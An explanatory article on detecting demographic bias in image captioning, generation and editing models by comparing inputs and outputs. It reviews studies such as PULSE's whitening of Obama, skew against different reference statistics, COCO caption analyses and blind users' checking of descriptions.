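# Comparing the inputs and outputs of image captioning and image generation models to find bias

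## What is compared, and with what

Image captioning models turn a picture into a short description. Image generation models turn a text, or a text and a photograph, into a picture. Both can misrepresent people, and a direct way to check is to compare the input with the output. If a photograph shows a woman at a lathe and the caption mentions a man, that single pair of input and output reveals the error. If a thousand requests for "an engineer" return 960 men, no single picture is wrong, but together they give a lopsided idea of who engineers are.

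### Captioners, generators and editors

A captioner takes an image and writes a description of it. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) give the example of a kitchen photograph whose caption mentions only wooden cabinets and black appliances. The captioner they studied used a vision model to pick out objects and features, and a language model to write the sentence one word at a time, each word depending on the words before it. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, can also write captions. The use researchers cite most often is describing images to blind people and people with low vision, who cannot easily check the caption against the picture.

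An image generator produces an image from a text prompt. Given "a photo of a nurse", it adds details that the prompt didn't specify, such as the nurse's face, clothes and surroundings. Most current generators start from random noise and turn it step by step into a picture that fits the prompt, so different noise produces a different nurse. Researchers can therefore submit the same prompt a hundred times and count how often particular features appear in the images.

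An image editing model takes an image and a written instruction and returns a changed image. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave such models a portrait and an instruction to depict the person as a cleaner or janitor. A user would presumably expect to see the same person in work clothes.

All of these systems learn from large collections of images paired with text, which was written by paid workers in some collections and came from the web with the image in others. From these pairs, a model learns which words go with which visual features and which things usually appear together. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label almost 200 million people in a web collection of 400 million pairs. About 42% looked like men and 35% like women, and the rest were mixed or unclear.

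Patterns common in the training data matter most when the input leaves details unspecified. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, argue that a model is then likely to fall back on correlations it learned in training. Measurements by Girrbach and colleagues support this, at least for gender. They counted how often thousands of words for social roles and traits occurred with pictures of women rather than men in a collection of training data. A linear fit on those counts accounted for roughly 60–70% of the variation in gender bias from word to word in models trained on that collection or similar ones.

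### Contradicting, adding and leaving out

An output can contradict its input. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a test of programs that look for caption errors, lists typical cases, such as a caption that calls a dog a cat or mentions "three people" when the image shows two. Image generators make such errors too. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Dai, Liu and colleagues asked Qwen-Image for "a woman mover helping with relocation" and got a man in every image they sampled.

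An output can also add something. *AGIC* (2025), which presents a captioning method, includes an error analysis in which one caption mentions a dog although the picture contains none. For an image example, Dai and colleagues gave four generators a prompt about a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony. All four produced a white couple, though the prompt names no race. These additions differ in an important way. The photograph shows that there is no dog, so the caption is false. Nothing in the wedding prompt rules out a white couple, so that image is acceptable taken alone. (The research literature is loose about this: "hallucination" covers contradictions in *HalDec-Bench* and additions in *AGIC*.)

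Finally, the output may leave something out. A caption of a street scene may omit one of the people in it. Seo and colleagues describe an image-editing model that received a portrait with an instruction to show the person as a wheelchair user and returned it with no visible change. They call this soft erasure.

Omissions in captions are harder to judge than the other departures, because every caption omits nearly everything. Nobody would fault the kitchen caption for not mentioning the floor. But the choice of what to mention is subjective, and Wang and colleagues point out that this leaves a lot of room for treating groups differently. They give the hypothetical example of a captioner that mentions a paintbrush only when a person with light skin holds it. Each of those captions would be a reasonable summary of its photograph. Omissions are also harder to detect. A reader can spot a demeaning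 word from the caption alone, but can spot a missing person only by comparing the caption with an independent record of what the photograph contains, such as labels or human-written captions.

Whether a detail counts as an addition depends partly on the purpose of the text. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish descriptions, which convey what is visible, from captions in the older sense, which explain a picture or supply background. For a portrait of Michelle Obama, a description would mention that she is seated and looking at the viewer, while a caption might give her full name, year of birth and birthplace, which the picture can't show. Most technical work ignores this distinction, and web text contains both kinds, so a captioning model trained on web text may well add facts that no photograph could show.

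Image editing models take two inputs, an image and an instruction, so their output has to be compared with both. Suppose a model is told only to make the person in a portrait a janitor, and it also changes the person's apparent race. The output contradicts the portrait and adds something the instruction did not ask for. Seo and colleagues call such a change stereotype replacement when it follows a stereotype. An evaluation that compared the output only with the instruction would miss the change, because the output does show a janitor.

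### Inputs that leave something open

An input is underspecified when it leaves open something that the output must specify. For example, the phrase "an engineer" does not specify a gender, but an engineer in a picture usually appears to have one. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that all but the most trivial texts and pictures are incomplete, and that texts omit different things from pictures. An English description of a boss addressing workers can omit the boss's gender, the texture of the carpet and the position of the light source, but a picture of the scene has to show something for most of these.

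*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) provides data for estimating how often a picture makes gender clear. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues generated 575,000 images from prompts such as "a person working as" followed by an occupation. They discarded images with no person, with nobody whose gender was discernible, or with both men and women, which left about 94%.

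Hutchinson and colleagues describe two ways around this. The first, "ambiguity in, ambiguity out", keeps the image as vague as the text by showing, for example, a stick figure or a person who faces away. The second, "ambiguity in, diversity out", returns a set of images that spans the possible readings, so that "a boss" yields many different people. They expect the second to be more practical in most cases, which seems right, since people who ask for a picture of a boss rarely want a stick figure.

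If a generator cannot avoid adding details to a prompt, adding them is not in itself bias. A single picture of a man is a legitimate reading of the prompt "a boss". Any bias lies in what the generator adds over many attempts. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that two commercial generators, given the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each had strong demographic defaults, and that these defaults differed between the two. Both generators received the same words, so the words alone cannot explain the people in the pictures.

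Captioners face the reverse problem when a photograph does not show a person's gender, but they can avoid it by writing "the person", an option generators mostly lack. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested whether models do this. It showed four VLMs images of faceless or obscured figures at work in 15 occupations, typically 60 images for each. Asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models gave gender-neutral answers almost every time. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes assigned a gender, usually male; it did so for 80% of the delivery drivers.

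The researchers then asked the same models to guess "male or female" in one word. All four answered "male" for every firefighter and for 88–97% of the hairdressers, although women make up 92% of US hairdressers. So a model that writes neutral captions may still have a default gender, and the captions may be neutral only because the wording of the request let the model leave gender out. But a forced guess is an artificial task, and someone who reads only the neutral captions never sees the guess.

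### Faithful outputs in a skewed set

Whether an output is faithful to its input is a separate question from whether a set of outputs treats groups differently, though the two are easy to confuse. A set of pictures can be heavily skewed even if every picture in it is faithful to its input.

*DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared slow image generators with the faster versions meant to replace them. Given a prompt for a car with no colour specified, both versions drew plausible cars but favoured different colours. No individual image was wrong, and the difference appeared only across repeated samples. The usual quality scores did little to help find this difference. Changes in CLIP score, a common automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt, explained only about 5% of the variation in colour shift between objects.

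The same separation appears in pictures of people. Dai and colleagues gave four generators 1,831 prompts that left a stereotyped attribute open. A VLM then judged whether each image matched its prompt and scored how strongly it showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its images and had the highest average stereotype score, 3.49. Google's Nano Banana 2 matched in 98.2% and had the lowest, 3.16, though it returned no image for about a fifth of the requests. The two most faithful generators thus sat at opposite ends of the stereotype scale. (The scores say little about everyday prompts, because the researchers had kept only prompts on which Qwen-Image already leaned toward the stereotype.)

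Making images more faithful to the prompt may even make them less varied. Generators often have a guidance setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. In *MINETHEGAP*, Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025) raised this setting on three versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, for 45 prompts with 15 images each, and their bias score rose with it. The score measures how much of the range of plausible readings the images fail to cover, so it would also be high for a generator that rendered every nurse in black and white. The result is therefore evidence about variety in general, not about gender or race in particular.

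The two goals can still be compatible. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) proposes a method for reducing demographic bias in generators and illustrates its aim with the prompt "a male art teacher". The people in the images should stay male, as specified, while unspecified attributes can vary.

Measuring faithfulness can also reveal bias when a model is more faithful to some inputs than to others. Dai and colleagues also wrote prompts that named the attribute. Qwen-Image produced the attribute in 72% of images when it matched the stereotype and in 48% when it contradicted the stereotype. Each image without the attribute is unfaithful to its prompt, and the gap between the rates is a difference in treatment. A captioner that miscounted people equally often, regardless of who they were, would be unreliable, but this comparison would give no reason to call it biased.

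### Skew depends on the reference

Skew is the difference between a group's share of a set of outputs and its share of the reference they are compared with. In an invented example, a generator produces 100 images of engineers, 10 of which show women. Women make up 20% of engineers in the country concerned and 25% of the engineers in the generator's training images.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Women in the outputs | Skew | Meaning |
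|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 10% | −40 points | The images are far from balanced |
| Workforce | 20% | 10% | −10 points | Women appear half as often as they do in the job |
| Training images | 25% | 10% | −15 points | The generator shows women less often than its training images did |

The images are the same in every row. The 40-point skew does not identify its cause, and a generator that matched this workforce exactly would still be 30 points short of equal shares. Comparing the generator only with the workforce shows a gap of 10 points, but misses that the generator fell 15 points below its training images, which had a share of women 5 points higher than the workforce. Allowing for chance, a count of 10 women in 100 images is compatible with a long-run rate of about 5% to 17%. That range excludes every reference in the table but would include a workforce share of 15%.

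The choice of reference also changes the result with real figures. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Women made up 3–4% of the engineers in the images, compared with 16% in the US workforce, so the skew is 12–13 percentage points relative to the workforce and 46–47 relative to equal shares. For pilots, even the direction of the skew depends on the reference. Women are 9% of US pilots and made up 12–20% of the pilots generated by the three older versions, so those images over-represent women relative to the workforce but under-represent them relative to equal shares.

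A reference can also be vague. The prompt "cleaner" could correspond to US janitors, of whom about 29% are women, or to maids and housekeepers, of whom about 89% are. Gupta and Brown used a blended 46%. Their generators drew women in 8–20% of cases, which is below all three figures, but the shortfall could be anywhere from 9 to 81 percentage points.

Other comparisons use other references. Model-written captions are often compared with the captions that humans wrote for the same photographs. Yin and colleagues used the slower generator as a baseline and explicitly not as an ideal. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves "bias" for the measured disparity and "fairness" for the standard that outputs ought to meet, so a skew in this sense is only a measurement. The right reference remains in dispute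 because any target distribution is a normative choice, as *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) acknowledges.

A model amplifies bias when its outputs are more skewed than its training data. In the invented example, the training images were 25 points short of equal shares and the outputs were 40 points short, so the generator amplified the bias. If it had produced 25 women, it would have reproduced the skew of its data without amplifying it, though that may still be undesirable.

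Papers measure "amplification" against different baselines. Gupta and Brown use "amplification gap" for the distance between a model's outputs and the workforce. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compare outputs with the training data and explain why the difference matters. Comparing outputs with training data tests whether the model reflects what it learned from, while comparing them with real-world statistics tests how well the data and the model together reflect reality. A generator could match its training images and still misrepresent reality if those images were unrepresentative.

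### Perceived attributes

All of these counts require a person or program to decide who in a picture is a woman. Studies record perceived gender, race, skin tone or age, meaning what an observer or classifier infers from the image. For generated pictures, only perceived attributes can be recorded, because the people shown do not exist and have no identity of their own. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) makes this point about gender, and adds that only 6 of the 36 papers it covers considered gender categories beyond man and woman.

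A photograph, unlike a generated image, shows a real person, who may not identify with the label. Wang and colleagues count it as a harm when a system imposes identity categories on people without their consent. A captioner that writes "a woman" can do this, and so can researchers who label photographs to study captioners. Recording the label as "perceived" limits the claim to how the person looks to others, but it does not remove the problem.

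Viewers also respond to appearance. If a hundred pictures of engineers seem to show ninety men and ten women, viewers get that impression regardless of anyone's identity. Using appearance has a drawback when the reference data measure something else. Workforce statistics, for example, come from survey answers, so a skew measured against them is the difference between what an observer or classifier saw in pictures and what people reported in a survey.

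## What one input and its output can show

Public arguments about bias in image models often begin when someone posts a single input beside its output and readers compare the two by eye. Two of the best-known cases involve photographs of real people, and a third comes from a research paper on captions.

### The blurred photograph of Barack Obama

In June 2020 a Twitter user gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that makes sharp faces from blurred ones. An article archived by the AI Incident Database describes the result as a man with white skin, blue eyes and brown hair. Robert Osazuwa Ness, a research engineer, said in Vice's *This image of a white Barack Obama is AI's racial bias problem* that the example was poignant because Obama was still recognisable in the blurred version.

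PULSE generates a sharp face that should closely match a blurred input when shrunk. It doesn't recover the original face, because many different sharp faces shrink to the same blurred image, as Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) explain. The program starts with a random face from StyleGAN, a generator trained on photographs of faces from Flickr. At each step, it shrinks the face, compares the result with the blurred input and adjusts the face to reduce the difference. It returns the final face after 100 steps.

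By that standard, the white man could be a good answer, because blurring his face would give roughly the same pixels as blurring Obama's. The white man's features add detail that isn't in the pixels, and that detail is wrong when compared with the original photograph.

PULSE's creators said that it produced white faces much more often than faces of people of colour, probably because of StyleGAN's training data. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, also pointed to the data. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that focusing on data alone played down bias in the research community, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, a news article on the dispute. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed the search procedure instead. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reports that he ran a different search with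 the same StyleGAN model and the same blurred photo of Obama, and got more non-white faces.

Menon and colleagues tested several explanations. They changed which region of StyleGAN's possible faces PULSE searched and tried many random starting points, but neither seemed to matter. They also ran PULSE five times on each of 100 faces per group. It found a face that matched the blur in 79% of runs for Black people, 83% for white people and 90% for Latino people. They thought these differences were too small to explain the problem. (*Image Resolution in Black and White* wrongly presents these figures as accuracy "with respect to race" after retraining. The team retrained nothing and counted any face that matched the blur as a success, whatever its race.) The remaining explanation was StyleGAN itself, and they cited an analysis in which 72.6% of its faces were white. Klingemann's result is hard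 to reconcile with their test of random starting points, unless his search reached faces that PULSE's could not.

Later experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) ran PULSE with a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats. PULSE turned 80% of the blurred cats into dogs, but only 2% of the blurred dogs into cats. At those error rates, inputs with the same 80:20 mix would produce about 94% dogs, so the method would amplify the imbalance in its training data.

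An example with eight dogs and two cats illustrates their explanation. Suppose a cat is twice as likely as a dog to produce a certain blurred image. The odds that the image shows a dog are then 8 × 1 to 2 × 2, or 2 to 1. A program that always returns the most likely answer will return a dog every time it receives this image, and will be wrong whenever the animal is a cat. Jalal and colleagues recommend drawing the answer at random in proportion to the odds, which would return a cat a third of the time.

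Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, then varied both the training data and the method. They trained each of five such programs twice, once on racially balanced faces and once on a set that was more than 80% white, and tested them on 1,400 blurred faces. With the mostly white training set, PULSE returned a face of a different perceived race 65% of the time. Balanced data reduced this only to 59%. For another method, DDRM, the figure fell from 68% to 36%. Some of the improvement may be due to the size of the balanced set, which was about four times as large. Even with balanced data, PULSE's output was still skewed. When the blurred images were too coarse to carry any information about race, a classifier labelled almost all the faces PULSE produced as Southeast Asian or Latino, and none as white.

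### The professional headshot

On 14 July 2023 (Business Insider, 2023), Rona Wang, a 24-year-old Asian American who had recently graduated from MIT, posted a photograph of herself alongside the image an AI app had made from it. According to The Boston Globe's *An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more 'professional.'* (2023), she had uploaded the photograph, which showed her in a red MIT sweatshirt, to Playground AI and asked for "a professional LinkedIn profile photo". The result was nearly identical to the original, except that she had lighter skin and blue eyes.

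Suhail Doshi, the company's founder, replied within two hours that the models "aren't instructable like that" and that the company hoped to solve the problem. He declined an interview with The Boston Globe, but asked whether rolling a 1 once would prove a die biased towards 1. Luu's *A discussion of discussions on AI bias* quotes an online commenter with the same objection: "Shows one result." Wang acknowledged that the picture might be a blip, though she thought that most of the "professional" people in the training photographs might have been white.

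One result doesn't establish a tendency, as Doshi said, but it can show a fault. An image editor asked for a professional-looking portrait isn't supposed to change the person's eye colour even once, whereas the fair die in Doshi's comparison is supposed to show a 1 now and then. Doshi more or less conceded the fault when he wrote that the app "definitely can't preserve identity of a face".

Wang's single input and output can't show whether the fault affected some groups more than others, and an app that altered every face at random would be unreliable rather than biased. Some of the commenters Luu quotes even said that many image models lean towards Asian faces. An audit that gives an editor many portraits with the same instruction can settle the question.

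### Captions with "indians" and "mexican"

*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) shows three photographs, each with a human caption and a model-generated one. The human caption for the first describes people watching a horse and carriage go by, while the model's caption is "A group of indians standing around in inflatable blue." For the second, the human caption describes a crowded farmers market, and the model's caption describes "a street scene with a focus on a mexican restaurant". The researchers judged that neither "Indian" nor "Mexican" applied. The model's caption for the third mentions "asian businesses", and the human caption also places the street in an Asian country.

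These captions caused no public controversy. The researchers ran six captioners on about 11,000 photographs, and the one that produced these captions used a racial or cultural term in 14 of them, or roughly 1 in 800. For 10 of those 14 photographs, the human captions contained no such term.

That doesn't prove the term false in all ten cases, because people often leave out race and nationality even when the picture shows some sign of them, so someone has to check each photograph. A racial term also isn't an error in itself. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which some blind people wanted captions to include race in certain contexts. "Indians" is a problem here because nothing in the photograph supports it.

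### Why one pair can't show a tendency

An input and its output can prove an error only if the input has enough information to check the detail in question. The market photograph shows whether there is a Mexican restaurant in view, but the prompt "an engineer" doesn't specify gender.

Even a proven error is weak evidence of how often the error happens, partly because people share the pairs that surprise them. Wang had tried several portrait generators, some of which gave her disjointed fingers or distorted features, and this picture stood out. If an app lightens one face in a thousand and 100,000 people try it, about a hundred of them will have a striking pair to post, and those pairs will look just like pairs from an app that lightens half of all faces.

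Outputs also vary from run to run. Klingemann told The Verge that millions of faces might fit the blurred image of Obama equally well, and that a few samples were not enough to judge an algorithm. Repeating the test is an easy way to learn more. Ness ran PULSE on his own computer and confirmed that the original post was not fake. He or others also got white-looking faces from photographs of Lucy Liu, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Kamala Harris and Ness himself.

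Including Obama, that makes five examples, which is still not many. If 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces are white, a program that returned random StyleGAN faces whatever the input would produce five white faces in a row about 20% of the time. So these examples are consistent with a general tendency to produce white faces, but they can't show whether PULSE made StyleGAN's skew worse. Investigating that took larger experiments, like the one with cats and dogs.

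### How many pictures are enough?

The same kind of calculation applies to text prompts. Suppose a generator draws men and women equally often, and produces each image independently of the others. The chance that four pictures of "an engineer" all show men is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16. For ten pictures, it is 1 in 1,024. Four men in a row are therefore weak evidence that the generator doesn't draw men and women equally often, and ten are strong evidence.

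The answer depends heavily on the reference. If the reference is 80% men, ten men in a row occur about 11% of the time. The last row of the table uses the US engineering workforce, which is about 84% men.

| Men in the reference | Chance of four men in a row | Chance of ten men in a row | Shortest run with a chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 41% | 11% | 14 |
| 84% | 50% | 17% | 18 |

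If someone posts ten generated images of engineers and all of them show men, that is good evidence that the generator doesn't draw men and women equally often. It isn't good evidence that the generator draws a smaller share of women than the profession has.

These figures also assume that nobody picked out the run after seeing it. If 1,000 people each request ten engineers from a perfectly balanced generator, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten men, and that person is the most likely to post the result. The draws must be independent too. Four variations that an app returns on one picture are closer to one draw than to four.

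### Faults that nobody had measured

Despite these limits, comparing a pair by eye is useful because it requires no access to the model or its training data, and anyone who can see the input and output can check the conclusion. It can also reveal faults that the developers never thought to measure.

PULSE is a good example. Its creators had 40 people rate the quality of its faces from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.60, close to the 3.74 for real photographs. An automatic quality score put PULSE ahead of the real photographs. But neither score measures whether a sharp, realistic face is the right race. The test photographs came from a collection of celebrity faces, and the creators told Vice that a closely related collection was nearly 90% white. The Verge reports that they didn't notice the bias until the tool became widely available. Deborah Raji, a researcher in AI accountability, told The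 Verge that failing to test for it was astounding negligence.

The Obama picture showed people what to test. Menon and colleagues added results by race to their paper, and Jalal, Laszkiewicz and their colleagues later ran experiments. Other faults became widely known through shared examples, such as Gemini's historical images in 2024 and the chains in which users repeatedly asked for an "exact replica" of a photograph.

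### When the reader can't see the picture

Blind people who rely on captions can't make this comparison by eye. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people, all but one of them totally blind, about how they check the output of description apps. Many first try an app on things they already know. One participant used it in a familiar bar and found that it named brands the bar didn't sell. Others use touch or sound. An app described one package as a possible ice pop, but the package's owner could feel that it held corn on the cob.

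Participants also ask sighted people, or run the same picture through a second app. The second app doesn't always give them a clear answer. One person got "clock" from one app and "hat" from another, and wasn't sure that either was right. Another participant had an app read out the extension number of their office phone, then dialled it and reached the school counsellor.

Some of the errors concerned people and their identities. One participant owned a T-shirt with a picture of an Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian culture, and an app described the dancer as an animal. Another app called a participant's white cane a "hiking pole", and still called it that when the participant asked whether it was a white cane. Both people caught the error because they already knew what was in the picture. They would not have known this about a stranger's photograph, and would have had nothing to touch or dial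 to check the description. Blind users may also not know what the camera captured. One participant wondered whether their own picture-taking had caused some of the inaccuracies.

*More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) found the same difficulty in interviews with 19 blind and low-vision users. Participants found descriptions easiest to check when they already knew something about the content, which is when they needed the descriptions least. They preferred to ask a person about high-stakes information, such as medical or financial details. This is sensible, but they have to know in advance which descriptions will matter.

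People who can't check the input can instead compare several outputs with each other. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people and nine images. For three of the images, each participant got a single description. For another three, they got a list of nine descriptions, made by running three VLMs three times each. For the other three, they got a digest that merged nine descriptions and showed where they agreed and disagreed. Participants had up to four minutes per image to name claims that seemed incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion, and then rated how reliable the description was.

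| | Single description | List of nine | Digest of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged as unreliable, per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Incorrect claims rightly flagged, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Seeing the differences helped people find many more errors and lowered their trust. Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred having several descriptions to having one. Confident wording could mislead people who saw only one description. One participant judged the description of a chart very reliable because it contained no hedging, though that chart was among the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors. Lower trust was reasonable here because the researchers had chosen difficult and ambiguous images. The experiment can't show whether people would also lose trust in accurate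 descriptions of easy images. They might, since participants sometimes distrusted a correct detail only because few of the descriptions mentioned it.

Comparing descriptions also exposes only the errors on which models disagree. If a blind user had asked the four VLMs in Marin-Llobet and colleagues' test to guess the gender of a faceless hairdresser, all four would probably have answered "male", and the user might have trusted the answer more because they agreed.

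There is also little evidence yet on descriptions of people. Chen and colleagues tried their system on some pictures of people, but GPT-4o refused to describe them, and the other two models produced vague descriptions such as "The person has well-defined eyebrows." No participant chose to test the system on a picture of a person.

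## Generated captions compared with photographs and human captions

A corpus study compares a model's captions with the photographs and with human captions, across thousands of photographs. Each photograph has a label for the perceived gender or skin tone of the person shown, several captions written by people and one written by the model. Researchers count how often the model's captions contradict the photographs, and check whether the errors or the wording differ between groups. Most of these studies use COCO (Common Objects in Context), a public collection of everyday photographs with five human captions each. Many captioning models were trained on COCO's captions, so researchers can also test whether the models amplify any bias in those captions.

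### Wrong gender words

*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced two measures. Gender error is the share of captions that mention a man when the photograph shows a woman, or the reverse. Neutral words such as "person" don't count as errors. Gender ratio is the number of captions with female words divided by the number with male words. The researchers compared this ratio in the generated captions with the ratio in the human captions.

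On COCO photographs in which men outnumbered women about three to one, a standard captioner used a male word for 34% of the women but a female word for only 4% of the men. It still got 34% of the women wrong when it was shown women and men equally often during training, so the shortage of women in the training data does not seem to explain these errors.

One explanation they offer is that balancing the people leaves the objects around them unbalanced. The captions give some support for this. Among captions that mentioned a person and a motorcycle, 40% of the human ones and 81% of the model's used a male word. Among those that mentioned a person and an umbrella, 40% of the human ones and 64% of the model's used a female word.

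A captioning model can also get the gender word right while relying on the wrong part of the photograph. The researchers covered small patches of a photograph one at a time to find the patch that mattered most for the word "man" or "woman". That patch was on the person in only 43% of tests, compared with 21% for a patch chosen at random. A model that writes "man" whenever there is a motorcycle will often be right, and comparing its captions with the photographs will reveal the problem only if a photograph shows a woman riding one.

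Burns and colleagues then built a captioner called Equalizer. Its training rewarded equal probabilities for "man" and "woman" when a mask covered the person, and a clearly higher probability for one of them when the person was visible. The error rate fell to 13% for women, partly because Equalizer wrote neutral words more often, and stayed at about 5% for men.

### Counting what appears together

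The usual formula for bias amplification is a year older. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, counted how often an activity or object appears with each gender:

bias(cooking, woman) = count(cooking, woman) ÷ [count(cooking, woman) + count(cooking, man)]

In the training pictures of cooking, 66% of the cooks were women. In the model's output for new pictures, 84% were, so the model amplified the bias by 18 percentage points. A model's overall score was the average of this difference over all the activities or objects that appeared more often with one gender in the training data.

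Their models listed activities and objects rather than writing captions, but the formula works for any output whose words can be counted. The average amplification was 3.6 points across 66 kinds of object in COCO, and 8.1 points for objects that already appeared with one gender more than 70% of the time. Keyboards and computer mice appeared more often with men in the training data, and the models increased this skew by more than 10 points for each. A model that chooses the likelier answer whenever a picture is unclear tends to amplify bias in this way, just as PULSE turned most blurred cats into dogs.

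The formula works less well for captions. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) points out that it treats "cooking" and "making dinner" as unrelated and counts "a man is not cooking" as cooking. The formula also ignores the overall shortage of women. COCO has 2.25 men for every woman, so men make up about 69% of the people. An object that appears with men 60% of the time counts as leaning male, even though women's share of its appearances is higher than their overall share.

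### Skin tone and race in COCO

The study that reported the captions about "indians" and a "mexican restaurant" covered skin tone as well as gender. Its lead author is Dora Zhao, not the Jieyu Zhao who led the 2017 work on amplification. Earlier researchers had taken gender labels from the human captions, and these labels matched those made from the pictures only about two-thirds of the time. Dora Zhao and colleagues instead paid online workers to look at 28,315 people in 15,762 COCO photographs and record their perceived gender and skin tone. Three workers labelled each person, using a six-point skin tone scale that the team then divided into lighter and darker.

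In the photographs, people with lighter skin were 7.5 times as common as people with darker skin, and men were twice as common as women. Only 226 photographs, or 1.4%, were of women with darker skin.

The human captions were skewed in a different way. Their writers named a person's race 0.03% of the time when the person appeared white and 0.54% of the time, or 18 times as often, when the person appeared Black. About a quarter of the captions that called someone white also mentioned a person of another race. The researchers infer that the writers treated white as the norm and mentioned race when someone was not white. The human captions also contained racial, homophobic and sexist slurs.

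Most of the captioners were less biased in their use of racial terms than the people they learned from. Five of the six never used one, and the sixth produced the 14 racial or cultural terms described earlier. The researchers doubt that rarity alone explains this. "Japanese" occurs 69 times in the human training captions, but one captioner, AoANet, never used it. AoANet did use the similarly rare words "uncooked" and "soaked", but only two and six times, so the absence of "Japanese" could easily be chance. All three newer models did produce captions with offensive language.

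The researchers scored the captions with several automatic metrics. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches the human captions. Four of the six models scored 1.9 to 3.2 points higher on it for photographs of people with lighter skin, a small gap given that these models' overall scores were above 90. SPICE, which compares the objects and attributes that captions mention, showed no clear gap for any model. The captions were probably about equally accurate for both groups, but worded slightly more like the human ones when the person had lighter skin.

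Dora Zhao and colleagues warn that bias appears to be growing as captioners improve. The CIDEr scores only weakly support this. Att2in, one of the older models, had a gap of 2.7 points, larger than the newer AoANet's 1.9.

Wording can also differ because the photographs differ. To control for this, the researchers selected 876 photographs of similar scenes showing people with different skin tones. They then trained classifiers to guess the person's skin tone from the caption alone. They report the chance that a classifier correctly tells which of two captions describes the person with darker skin, so random guessing would score 50%.

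A classifier that used the general meaning of the caption scored 69% on human captions but only 52–56% on the models' captions. One that used only the presence of 100 common words scored 62% on human captions and 63–68% on the models'. People therefore seem to have described similar scenes differently depending on skin tone, while the models gave similar content in slightly different words. AoANet's captions, for example, used "road" more for people with darker skin and "street" more for people with lighter skin. This difference is harmless, but the researchers note that a word like "articulate" can carry a different meaning when applied to Black people. The test set had only 176 photographs, so there is only weak evidence that word choice differs more in the models' captions than in the human ones.

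### Guessing gender from the rest of the caption

A caption can get the gender word right and still stereotype the person in every other word. Hirota and colleagues designed a measure called LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning) to detect this. It tests how well a classifier can guess a person's gender after the gender words have gone, and whether the guess is easier from a model's captions than from human ones. It works as follows:

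1. Take equal numbers of photographs of women and men, with their human captions and the model's captions.
2. Mask every gender word. One of the model-written captions that the researchers examined becomes "a BLANK in a white dress holding an umbrella".
3. Align the vocabularies. People use more varied words than models do, so replace each word in the human captions that the model never uses with a placeholder. If the model never writes "parasol", a human caption loses that word.
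4. Train one classifier to guess gender from the masked human captions, and another to guess it from the masked model captions.
5. Score each caption in a test set. If the guess is right, the score is the classifier's confidence. If it is wrong, the score is zero. Average the scores and multiply by 100.
6. Subtract the human captions' average from the model captions' average. A positive result means that the model amplified the bias.

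For the caption about the white dress, the classifier strongly favoured "female", say with 90% confidence. The caption then adds 0.9 to the total if the photograph shows a woman and nothing if it shows a man. If captions contained no gender clues, the classifier would be 50% confident and right half the time, so they would score 25.

Human captions scored about 39, well above 25. That isn't necessarily bias, because a woman in a photograph may really be wearing a white dress. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of such accurate details, since both sets of captions describe the same photographs. But it does so imperfectly, because if a model mentions clothes more often than people do, its captions will reveal gender more often even when every word is true.

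The researchers applied LIC to nine captioners, including Equalizer and the standard captioner on which it was based.

| | Standard captioner | With Equalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with the wrong gender word | 12.9% | 7.7% |
| Classifier score, human captions | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Classifier score, model captions | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| LIC | 7.2 | 11.8 |
| Amplification by the co-occurrence formula | 6.07 | 5.08 |

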